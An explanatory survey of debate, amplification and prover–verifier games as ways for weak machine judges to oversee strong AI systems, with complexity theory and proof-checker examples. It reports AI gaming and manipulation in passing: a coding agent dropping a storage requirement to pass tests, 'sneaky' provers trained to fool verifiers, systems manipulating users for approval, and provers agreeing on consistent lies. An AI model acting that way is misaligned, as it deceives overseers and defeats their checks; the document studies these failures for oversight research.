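# Machine judges in debate, amplification and prover–verifier training

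## What is a machine-judged oversight game, and why would anyone want one?

An oversight game is a procedure for training or checking AI systems in which strong systems make and contest claims before a weaker judge. Researchers at OpenAI proposed two of the main kinds, debate and amplification, in 2018. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute proposed prover–verifier training in 2021. In a machine-judged oversight game, the judge is a program or a trained model, such as a proof checker that applies the rules of logic line by line or a small neural network that scores written arguments. In most writing on oversight games, the judge is a person or a stand-in for one. The prover is the strong, untrusted system that tries to get the judge to accept a claim, and a prover with an opponent is called a debater.

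Training pushes a machine-learning system towards whatever some signal scores highly, so something has to produce the signal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the signal can come from. A program can compute who won a game of Go, but for tasks like labelling images or driving a car well, people have to demonstrate the task or judge attempts at it. Other tasks, such as managing a country's economic policy or defending a large computer network, are "beyond human scale" because no single person can carry them out or properly assess them. Developers facing such a task tend to use a proxy they can measure, such as user satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained hard to get high satisfaction scores may learn to manipulate users into giving them.

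Length alone can also make work impractical for people to review. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts, where a person would have to read a whole contract closely to produce one training label. AI companies already face this problem every day. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It also quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that now looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverted changes. However, Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading lab using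 an oversight game in production.

### Three games and one question

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below one million. The answer is 78,498. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test a million numbers.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game in which two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a judge picks a winner. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many primes there are below one million. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims 78,500. Alice must then state how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and the two figures must add up to 78,500. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, which add up to 78,498, so at least one of Alice's is false. Bob, the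 opponent, points to a false one, and Alice has to split that half in turn. After about twenty halvings, only one number is in dispute, and the judge tests it. A false total always means a false figure for at least one half, so Alice loses as long as Bob chooses correctly each time. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no winning reply. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be settled for each setting.

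In amplification, an overseer, H, answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and giving these to copies of X, the system in training. To count the primes in a range, H asks one copy of X about the lower half and another about the upper half, then adds their replies. X learns to predict the answer that H and the copies reached together, which makes the copies more useful in the next round. At first X answers at random, so H can rely only on what H can work out alone, such as whether 7 is prime. X learns those answers first, then the answers for ranges of two numbers, then of four. Amplification has no opponent, and the judge's counterpart is H's task of combining the replies.

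Christiano and colleagues meant H to be a human expert, but in their experiments a hand-coded program split up the questions. They tried five toy problems, one of which asked for the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern. X learned almost as fast as a system trained directly on the right answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples from the overseer of how to split a question, while direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers also trained a second model to imitate H's decisions, so that H had less to do. The experiments do not show whether people can split up real questions as neatly as a program splits up a sum. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) also notes that the amplification step need not always use an actual human.

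Prover–verifier training differs from both in that the judge usually learns as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version in which the verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. In one task, the verifier had to say whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When an image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most plus-like patch, and the verifier rejected it. The same method works for primes. If the question is whether there is a prime between 1,300 and 1,310, the prover can send 1,301 for the verifier to test. There is no prime between 1,328 and 1,360, so any number the prover sends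 from that range will fail the test.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to written solutions of grade-school mathematics problems. They prompted a large language model to act as either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" prover. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and the sneaky prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier trained on a mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions. In the prime-count example, the helpful prover would write out a derivation of 78,498, and the sneaky prover would write an equally tidy derivation of some other number. "Legibility" in the title means how easily a human or machine reader can tell whether reasoning is correct.

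### What makes a judge good, and what kinds there are

A judge that accepts everything lets every true claim through and is worthless. A judge that rejects everything is never wrong about a false claim, and is worthless too. The theory of interactive proofs, which since the 1980s has studied how a weak verifier can question a powerful prover, therefore asks for two properties together. Completeness means that an honest prover can get every true claim accepted. Soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability. Anil and colleagues write f(x) = 1 when the correct answer to question x is "yes", p(x) for the message that prover p sends, and v(x, p(x)) for the verifier's verdict. In a version without the allowance for chance, the two conditions are:

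- Completeness: there is a prover p such that, for every x, v(x, p(x)) = f(x).
- Soundness: for every prover p and every x, if v(x, p(x)) = 1, then f(x) = 1.

One good prover is enough to establish completeness, but soundness has to hold against every prover, including those nobody has built yet. A verifier's good record against today's provers therefore cannot by itself establish soundness.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Among machine judges, exact checkers fit that description. They are programs that apply fixed rules, such as a proof checker, a code executor or an implementation of a board game's rules. Irving and colleagues considered this kind of judge from the beginning, describing AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, as "our debate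 model with human judge replaced with rules of Go". Two copies of AlphaZero take turns making moves, and even a novice can count the score at the end.

Proof checkers are machine judges that can verify a proof much faster than a person could read it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Cutts (2026) estimates in *AI is turning math into a science* that a person would need more than 13 working years to read them. Several proof checkers had accepted the proof by the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities,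 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), even though mathematicians could not yet follow the argument.

A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a formula, but people must still read that formula and decide whether it means what they intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The specification gap is the difference between what a machine judge tests and what its designers wanted it to test.

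The gap matters most for a formal verifier, which checks software or another design against a written specification. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a compression program whose developers used Lean to prove that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. The proof covers every input within its assumptions, while ordinary tests cover only selected inputs. Lorica also recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and passed all its tests. A formal verifier would have caught this only if someone had written the requirement down.

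A learned verifier is a model trained to score whether an answer or argument is correct. It can read ordinary prose, which exact checkers cannot, but its completeness and soundness are matters of degree. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same family of models, and in practice settle for a low rate of false acceptances under attacks of limited strength. *Trust but Verify* (2026) observes that a language model used as a verifier may reject valid arguments and miss flawed ones when it works near the limit of its competence.

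### The argument from human models

Cost alone might justify a machine judge. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a further argument, which concerns what the strong system learns from its judge. A human model is, roughly, a representation inside an AI system of how people think, judge or react. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures they actually use to evaluate things, such as approving of whatever looks good in the time available, and human models capture these procedures.

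Suppose engineers want an AI system to design a city's transit network. They first test it on invented cities, and its proposals look good. If the system worked only from knowledge of transport, a good-looking plan is fair evidence of a good plan. If it also has an accurate model of what reviewers approve of, it can win approval with a plan that merely looks good, and the reviewers should expect to be fooled wherever such a plan is easier to compose than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information: the more the system's outputs depend on a model of the reviewers, the less independent the reviewers' audit is. They compare the system to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose marks become a worse and worse measure of how well the student understands the subject.

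Avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely. Engineers who debug the system and discard designs that look bad will, over many versions, select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions, whereas in a system with a human model it acts within the system's own optimisation, and far more often.

Their other main worry is manipulation. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. Engineers may not build quite what they intended, so designs close to the intended one matter too. A system that accurately predicts people's reactions in order to serve them already has much of what it would need to steer those reactions or hide its activity from them, and a modest bug might be enough to make it do so.

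Together, the two worries give a reason to avoid a human judge. A system rewarded through a person's approval benefits from modelling that person, whether or not its designers intended it to, and this brings its cognition closer to manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant list debate and amplification among the approaches that have human modelling built in, but add that the technical results might carry over if a purely algorithmic system supplied the feedback. In the prime-counting debate, for example, Alice gains nothing from knowing which errors people tend to overlook when the judge is a program that adds and tests for primality. Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their arguments decisive, and they concede that it is hard to specify useful tasks without reference to people.

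### Three places where people enter

Replacing the judge removes people from one part of the system. They can also be present in two others.

During training, a person can judge the debate by reading it and naming the winner. The judge's approval then feeds directly into the reward, which is the situation Kumar and Garrabrant describe.

The labels used to train a judge can come from people. To save human time, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to their paper, likewise says that the judges should eventually be humans or models trained on a sparse set of human judgements. No person judges the prover in such a game, but to win it must still satisfy a model of what people found convincing. The alternative is a computed label, which a program produces,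 for instance by comparing an answer with a known one.

A language model may also have learned from human writing during pretraining, before any game begins, and changing the judge does not remove what it learned. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

| Game | Judge during training | Labels that trained the judge | Pretraining text |
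|---|---|---|---|
| Debate before a person, with language models as debaters | A person | None | Human writing |
| The same debate before a reward predictor | A trained model | People's verdicts | Human writing |
| Helpful and sneaky provers (Kirchner and colleagues) | A small trained verifier | Computed from known answers | Human writing, including proofs and derivations |
| Toy amplification tasks (Christiano and colleagues) | A hand-coded program | None | None |

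The game of helpful and sneaky provers shows why it is useful to keep the columns separate. During training, no person judges a solution and a program supplies the labels, so people are nearly absent from the first two columns. But the prover and verifier both start as models already trained on a great deal of mathematics that people wrote to convince other people.

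## How much can a weak judge decide when two provers oppose each other?

In the prime-counting debate, a judge that could only add and test single numbers settled a question about a million of them. To find out how much such a limited judge can decide in general, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that reads a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H has to run in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The provers have no time limit. The central theorem about debate is therefore a theorem about machine judges, and only its extension to people is an analogy.

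### What each further statement adds

If H answers a question q alone, its verdict is H(q), and the questions within its reach make up the class P.

A prover helps when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if a prover supplies a list of 300 names, H only has to check 44,850 pairs. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate x, like this list, that a polynomial-time program can check. In symbols, the answer to q is yes exactly when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, where ∃ means "there exists". Whether P and NP are the same class was an open problem as of December 2026.

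Now suppose Alice claims that the largest such group has 300 members. A list of 300 names shows that a group of that size exists, but it doesn't rule out a group of 301. It is not clear that any short certificate could. We don't know whether NP is closed under complement, that is, whether "no" answers always have short certificates too (O'Connor, 2023, *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*).

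Adding an opponent solves this problem. Alice names 300 mutual friends, Bob replies with 301 names, and H checks both lists. If Alice is right, any list Bob sends will fail. The claim is true exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∀ means "for all". H checks only one of the possible replies, and relies on Bob, who wants to win, to have picked the most damaging one.

Each further statement adds another quantifier, and the resulting classes form the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every question that a program can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues matched the levels to ways of training a model:

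| Statements | Condition for "yes" | Class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| n, fixed | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | The same, with the number of statements growing | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

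These gains depend on P and NP being different, as Fortnow and most theorists believe. If they were equal, every level with a fixed number of statements would collapse into P, and the judge could in principle decide the problems at those levels without the provers.

### The halving method

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves the problem. Their two-line proof cites a textbook result that every PSPACE question has the alternating form in the last row of the table. The proof of that result uses repeated halving.

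A program with S bits of memory can be in only about 2^S different states, so if it stops, it stops within about that many steps. Alice claims that the program ends by answering "yes", and supports this by stating the contents of the memory halfway through the run. If the claim is false, the program doesn't get from the start to Alice's halfway state, or doesn't get from there to "yes", and Bob names a half that fails. Alice then states the midpoint of that half. After about S rounds they disagree about a single step, which H carries out. The run may be exponentially long, but H sees only about S snapshots of S bits each.

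Debate can't go beyond PSPACE either. A program with polynomial memory could play through every possible debate one after another, keeping only the current one in memory, and work out who wins. Hence the slogan DEBATE = PSPACE. (Interactive proofs with a single prover also reach PSPACE, by algebraic methods that halving does without.)

Counting primes is a PSPACE problem, because a program can go through the numbers one at a time and keep a running total. Here is a complete debate about how many of the numbers from 0 to 63 are prime. The correct count is 18, but Alice claims 19.

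| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's figures for the two halves | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 49 |

The judge tests 49 and finds that it is 7 × 7, so Alice loses. She had to put the surplus prime somewhere in the range, though she could choose where. Each doubling of the range adds only one round, so a debate about all the numbers below 10^100 takes 333 rounds. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10^50 steps.

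The idea of a weak judge hearing opposing provers is older than AI safety. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues in which unbounded provers convince a polynomial-time verifier. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the model with a weak verifier and two provers, one of them honest, to Feige and colleagues in 1988. The judge in that literature was always a machine. *Verde* (2025) puts the method to practical use for customers who pay outside companies to run machine-learning programs. If two companies return different outputs, a referee program uses binary search to find the step where their runs diverge and re-executes only that step.

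To identify Alice's false figure in each row of the table, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. If Bob couldn't count primes and picked a half at random each time, Bob would reach 49 in one debate out of 64, because only one half is false in each row. With a million numbers, the chance would be about one in a million.

### Cross-examination and the number of bits a judge reads

Halving keeps the judge's work polynomial, but the judge may still have to read a lot. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the bits a judge has to read, not the full length of the debate. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate combined, that a judge must read to decide the function correctly.

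Their main tool is cross-examination. Suppose the question is what a Boolean circuit outputs on some input. The circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice argues that the circuit outputs 0.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob either accepts this or points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own figures show a final output of 1, Bob can point to that instead.
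3. The judge reads which gate Bob has named, then reads the value Alice gave for it and the values of its two inputs. If they don't fit together, Bob wins.

If the output really is 0, Alice can write down the true values and Bob has no error to point to. If it is 1, Alice can end with 0 only by getting at least one gate wrong, which Bob then names, because the gates determine the output step by step from the input.

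Naming a gate takes log₂(size) bits, and checking it takes three more. For a circuit of 2^20 gates (about a million), the total is 23 bits, while Alice writes more than a million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a debate in which nobody writes out the whole computation. The provers start at the output and take turns naming an input of the current gate, until they reach a bit of the original input that the judge can look up. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit, plus one more, so a shallow circuit requires few bits. If the million gates were arranged in 1,024 levels, the judge would have to read 1,025 bits, compared with 23 with cross-examination.

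The provers can also debate the judge's computation, which leaves the judge less to check. By the 2018 theorem, any PSPACE question about an n-bit input has a debate with a polynomial-time judge. That judge's program can be translated into a circuit. The provers hold the debate as before, and then Alice writes out what every gate would compute from the transcript. Bob points to one bad gate, and a new judge checks only that gate. Because the circuit has polynomially many gates, Bob can identify one with at most a constant times log n bits.

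The converse also holds. A judge that reads at most a·log₂ n bits can read fewer than n^a different positions across all possible debates, so one can trim the debate to polynomial length and store the judge's whole behaviour in a look-up table of polynomial size. Together the two arguments prove the theorem PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}, where DQC stands for debate query complexity. The suffix "/poly" means the judge may use a helper string of polynomial length, such as this table, that depends on the length of the question but not on the question itself.

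A judge cannot do much better. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, which takes at least log₂ n queries. Allowing the judge to toss coins and err up to a third of the time saves at most three queries. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is roughly 20, but the method can need more because the constant in front of log n depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. If that circuit had n² gates, the method would need 43 queries. That is still very few, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues are too optimistic when they conclude, as a general rule, that about 20 queries suffice for an input of this size, however complex the problem.

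In other work, "cross-examination" means something stronger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes debates in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether a proposition is true. The opponent's answer then counts in the main debate. Because the opponent can't remember its earlier answers, it can't tailor a lie to fit them. In theory, this extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, where certificates may be exponentially long.

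### Provers that cannot compute for ever

The 2018 theorem assumes that the honest prover has unlimited computing time, which real AI systems don't have. It needs this assumption to cover all of PSPACE, because an honest prover may have to follow a computation for exponentially many steps to know the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this leaves open whether real models could play the honest side efficiently, and whether a liar would have the advantage once computing time is limited. The version published in 2024 adds that a debate could satisfy the theorem even if the honest prover could win only by searching through every possible solution.

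Doubly-efficient debate therefore requires both the honest prover and the judge to be efficient. The honest prover must run in polynomial time, and the judge must do far less work than that. The dishonest prover must lose even with unlimited time. When the computation depends on outside judgements, the theory represents them as an oracle that the judge may consult only a few times.

Their deterministic protocols use two familiar methods, halving and cross-examination. Suppose all parties have the code of a program that takes T steps, and Alice claims that it outputs 1. In the halving version, Alice states the program's memory at the midpoint, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this within that half. Bob can tell which half is wrong by running the program for half its length, then a quarter, and so on, which adds up to about one full run. In the cross-examination version, Alice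 writes out the entire run, Bob names one bad step, and the judge checks it. For a run of a trillion steps, the judge needs about 40 bits to locate the disputed step. Each honest prover needs time proportional to T log T, slightly more than it takes to run the program.

The method still saves the judge an enormous amount of work, but it covers fewer questions. Honest provers must be able to do the computation themselves, or at least check a certificate that Alice has found, so the questions come from P or NP and no longer from the whole of PSPACE. They could still debate the primes below a million, but not those below 10^100, because an honest Alice couldn't know the right figure.

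Li and colleagues have since designed a protocol that demands less of Bob. Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers in some field are sound and support it, and Alice lists two thirds of them as doing so. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly on the list, so Bob can pick a listed paper at random, without knowing which ones are bad, and have at least a 1/4 chance of finding one that doesn't belong. If Alice lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could overturn the conclusion, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses. The protocol works for arguments that can tolerate some errors, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of levels. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats the judge's answers as a black box can do substantially better.

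### Computations with random steps

In 2018, Irving and colleagues noticed another weakness of halving. Suppose the program is a simulation with some chance in every step, and the question is what typically happens. Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable. Bob then has no bad step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubted that practical systems could learn to play such a game.

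In doubly-efficient debate, the two provers, Alice and Bob, generate the randomness jointly. At each step Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, and each prover supplies a number between 0 and 1. The numbers come from separate copies of the provers that can't communicate, so neither side can adjust its number to the other's. The provers add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. If Alice says 0.75 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the result is 0.43 and the bit is 1. As long as one prover picks at random, the result is random. Alice can therefore lie only about the probability, and Bob can stop the debate at any step to dispute it. The judge then repeats that step many times and compares how often the bit is 1 with the probability Alice stated.

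But no number of repetitions will expose an arbitrarily small lie, and over T steps, errors of about 1/T each can add up to a completely different answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small errors can change the final result. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times ε. Their 2024 version illustrates this with a survey of n people who answer yes or no. The average answer hardly moves if a few respondents are slightly more likely to say yes, but a single answer can change whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so that question has no useful bound.

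Under this condition, lies smaller than about 1/K do no harm, and the judge can detect larger ones with a number of samples proportional to K². The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, which repeated debates and a majority vote can push as close to 1 as desired. If K stays fixed as T grows, the number of samples the judge needs also stays fixed. But with the constants in the written protocol, the judge needs about 20 million samples for one disputed step even when K = 1. The researchers also formalised the theorem in Lean with different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants. A program that can repeat a step with little compute might cope with millions of samples, but a panel of human raters could not.

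### What the guarantees rest on

The 2018 theorem assumes optimal play, but a judge can't tell whether play was optimal. If Bob raises no objection, Alice may be right or Bob may have missed the flaw. A judge that can't count on good play can rely only on what it checks directly, which limits it to NP. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play training should converge to optimal play, and they describe one way it could fail. Both provers could learn to be honest and, with no lies to practice on, lose the ability to expose them. One prover could then start lying again and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. The researchers call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

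Ability matters too, because if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest running both provers from the same network weights so that they are equally strong. The contest may still be unfair if hiding a flaw takes less work than finding it, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Doubly-efficient debate instead requires only that the honest prover be able to carry out the computation. The opponent's strength is then irrelevant, since no amount of computing power makes a false gate value follow from its inputs.

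Finally, at least one prover has to argue for the truth. Irving and colleagues allow both provers to give the same answer, and rely on the zero-sum reward to give Bob a reason to disagree when that answer is false. They considered rewarding both provers for honesty, but without an independent definition of honesty the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. Work on refereed computation assumes that one prover is honest. In the setting of *Verde*, if two companies return the same wrong output, the referee has no disagreement to search for. Using the same weights for both provers may make this worse, because two copies of one network are likely to overlook the same errors, and neither can point out to the judge an error that both have overlooked.

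## Is a second debater needed when the judge is an exact proof checker?

A debate gives the right verdict only if one of the provers knows the truth and argues for it. This condition is not needed when the judge is a proof checker and the claim has a complete formal proof of manageable length. Here φ denotes a claim in the checker's formal language, and V denotes the checker.

1. Alice submits φ with a proof π. V outputs 1 if every step of π follows from the rules, and 0 if not.
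2. If the rules are sound and the program applies them correctly, V(φ, π) = 1 means that φ is true.
3. Bob may object, but V takes only φ and π as inputs, so no objection can change the verdict. Pointing to a bad step doesn't help either, since V checks every step anyway.
4. If Bob thinks φ is false, he can submit a proof of "not φ". He can look for one without hearing a word from Alice, and if the rules are consistent, they can't both succeed.

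When the judge is an exact proof checker, the debate becomes two separate searches for a proof, and neither debater needs the other. As long as proofs have polynomial length, the game has only the power of NP, the level of the polynomial hierarchy that corresponds to a debate with a single statement.

The judge learns less from a rejected proof than from a lost debate. A debate always has a winner, but when V rejects the proof π, the claim φ remains undecided, because Alice may have made a mistake in proving a true theorem. Some claims have neither a proof nor a disproof under the given rules, as Gödel showed in 1931, and many more may have only proofs too long to write down.

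### How a proof checker decides

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to Hales. The user first writes a formal statement. The proof can then come from a person, an AI system or tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine reasoning. The result is always a proof term, an expression in a small core language, and a program called the kernel checks it. The kernel does nothing else. A bug in a tactic therefore can't make a false theorem pass, as Lean's reference manual points out. A dishonest prover can't make one pass either, for the same reason.

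For example, the proof term for "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a proof h of "A and B" and returns a pair, the second part of h followed by the first. The second part of h proves B and the first proves A, so the kernel determines that the pair proves "B and A", as required. If the prover had not swapped the parts, the pair would prove "A and B", and the kernel would reject the proof.

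Rocq is an older proof assistant than Lean, with a closely related core language. Its manual describes the kernel as a type checker, because a theorem's statement serves as the type of its proof term. Keeping the trusted code small and separate from everything else is called the de Bruijn criterion. According to *What is the kernel?*, Lean's kernel contains a table of named definitions, routines for substituting, evaluating and comparing expressions, and checks on new kinds of object, plus optional shortcuts for numbers and text.

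A proof can include a long computation, which the kernel has to carry out. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) proves that no three consecutive numbers in that range are all powerful. A number is powerful if each of its prime factors appears at least twice. The proof splits the range into chunks, and the kernel evaluates a yes-or-no test for each. Seven candidates remain, and each is ruled out because its middle number is not powerful. The smallest is 25, where 25 = 5² and 27 = 3³ are powerful but 26 = 2 × 13 is not. Lean could have run these tests much faster as compiled code, but the proof does not allow this because readers would then have to trust the whole compiler.

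The collapse argument also depends on the kernel having no serious bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, once AI models had become good at finding them. Users usually guard against such bugs by adding judges. They export the proof and run it through several independently written checkers, hoping that a bug in one won't be in the others. Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent.

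### One prover before a judge who tosses coins

Debate can settle any question in PSPACE, including many that seem to have no short proof. A single prover can do the same if the judge may ask it randomly chosen questions. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, credits this result to Shamir (1992). The result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions that a single-prover interactive proof can settle.

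*iSMC* (2026), which describes a program that checks designs and certifies its results interactively, notes that interaction adds power only when the verifier uses randomness. If Alice could predict the questions, she could write out all her answers in advance, and the conversation would be an ordinary proof.

The method turns a logical claim into a claim about the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs, then replaces the variables one by one with random numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so each replacement almost always turns a false claim into another false claim. The judge can check the last claim without help.

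Suppose Alice claims that 4 of the eight settings of three bits make "x and (y or z)" true. The correct count is 3. The polynomial x(y + z − yz) equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the count is its sum over the eight settings. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 matter. For each variable, Alice must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the figure she is defending. The judge then picks a random number, and her polynomial's value at that number becomes the next figure she must defend.

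| Variable | True polynomial | Alice's polynomial | Judge's number | Alice's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3x | 4x | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| y | 10y + 10 | 20y + 10 | 7 | 49 | 80 |
| z | 70 − 60z | 70 − 91z | 5 | 19 | 73 |

The judge never sees the columns with the true figures. But at the end the judge can put 10, 7 and 5 into the original formula, which gives 73, not 19, so Alice loses. In each round, the chance that the judge would pick the point where her line crosses the true one was at most 1 in 101, so her total chance of getting away with the false claim was less than 3%. With 100 variables, the sum would have 2^100 terms, but there would be only 100 rounds. The proof of Shamir's theorem adds further steps to cover the rest of PSPACE.

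An interactive proof can settle the same problems as a debate, but it can be harder for the prover. An honest Alice must know exact sums over all the inputs, not just good approximations, whereas in a debate she needs only the right next statement. AlphaZero finds strong moves in Go without having solved the game, and a debater might find good statements in a similar way. The algebra in the interactive proof also requires a complete description of the computation, so it doesn't work when the computation queries a black box such as human judgement.

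A second prover extends the judge's reach further only if the two can't talk to each other. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) compares this to questioning suspects who are trying to cover up a crime, whose stories the verifier can check against each other. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, compare several such protocols by the hardest class of questions each can decide. Simplified, the comparison looks like this:

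| Protocol | Provers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One message, then a verdict | One | NP |
| Many rounds of random questions | One | PSPACE |
| Debate | Two opponents | PSPACE |
| Many rounds of separate questioning | Two, without contact | NEXP |

### What an opponent still adds

Suppose Alice claims that White can force a win from some position in a board game within 20 moves. Unless someone finds a shortcut, a formal proof must give White's answer to every line of play by Black. With 30 legal replies at each of 20 turns, there are about 3.5 × 10^29 lines. If the claim is false, a proof of its negation may be just as long, but Bob can refute the claim by playing Black against Alice and surviving for 20 moves. The judge only has to apply the rules of the game. However, the verdict is no longer a proof, since Bob may have played badly if Alice wins.

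The other use of an opponent is to save work when the computation is too long for the judge to repeat. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this idea in 2011 under the name refereed delegation of computation. The judge re-executes only the first disputed step. *Verde* later applied this method to machine learning.

Rollups such as Arbitrum use a similar method with money at stake. They execute transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and post only the results to it. On Arbitrum, anyone can challenge a result within roughly a week, and a program on Ethereum judges the dispute.

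Suppose Alice posts the result of a computation that takes 2^30 steps (a little over a billion), and her run goes wrong at step 700,000,000. The computer's memory may be far too large to post, so she posts a hash of it, which is a 32-byte fingerprint that practically no other memory contents share.

- Her hash for the midpoint, step 536,870,912, matches Bob's, so the error comes later.
- Her hash for step 805,306,368 doesn't match, so the error lies between the two.
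- After 30 rounds, they agree on the memory after step 699,999,999 and disagree about the memory after the next step.

The program on Ethereum then executes step 700,000,000 and finds Alice's error. It needs only the few memory cells that the step uses. If the memory has 2^30 cells, Alice can use a chain of 30 further hashes, or 960 bytes, to show that one of these cells belongs to the agreed fingerprint. If Alice had been right and Bob wrong, the search would have ended at a step that Alice had executed correctly.

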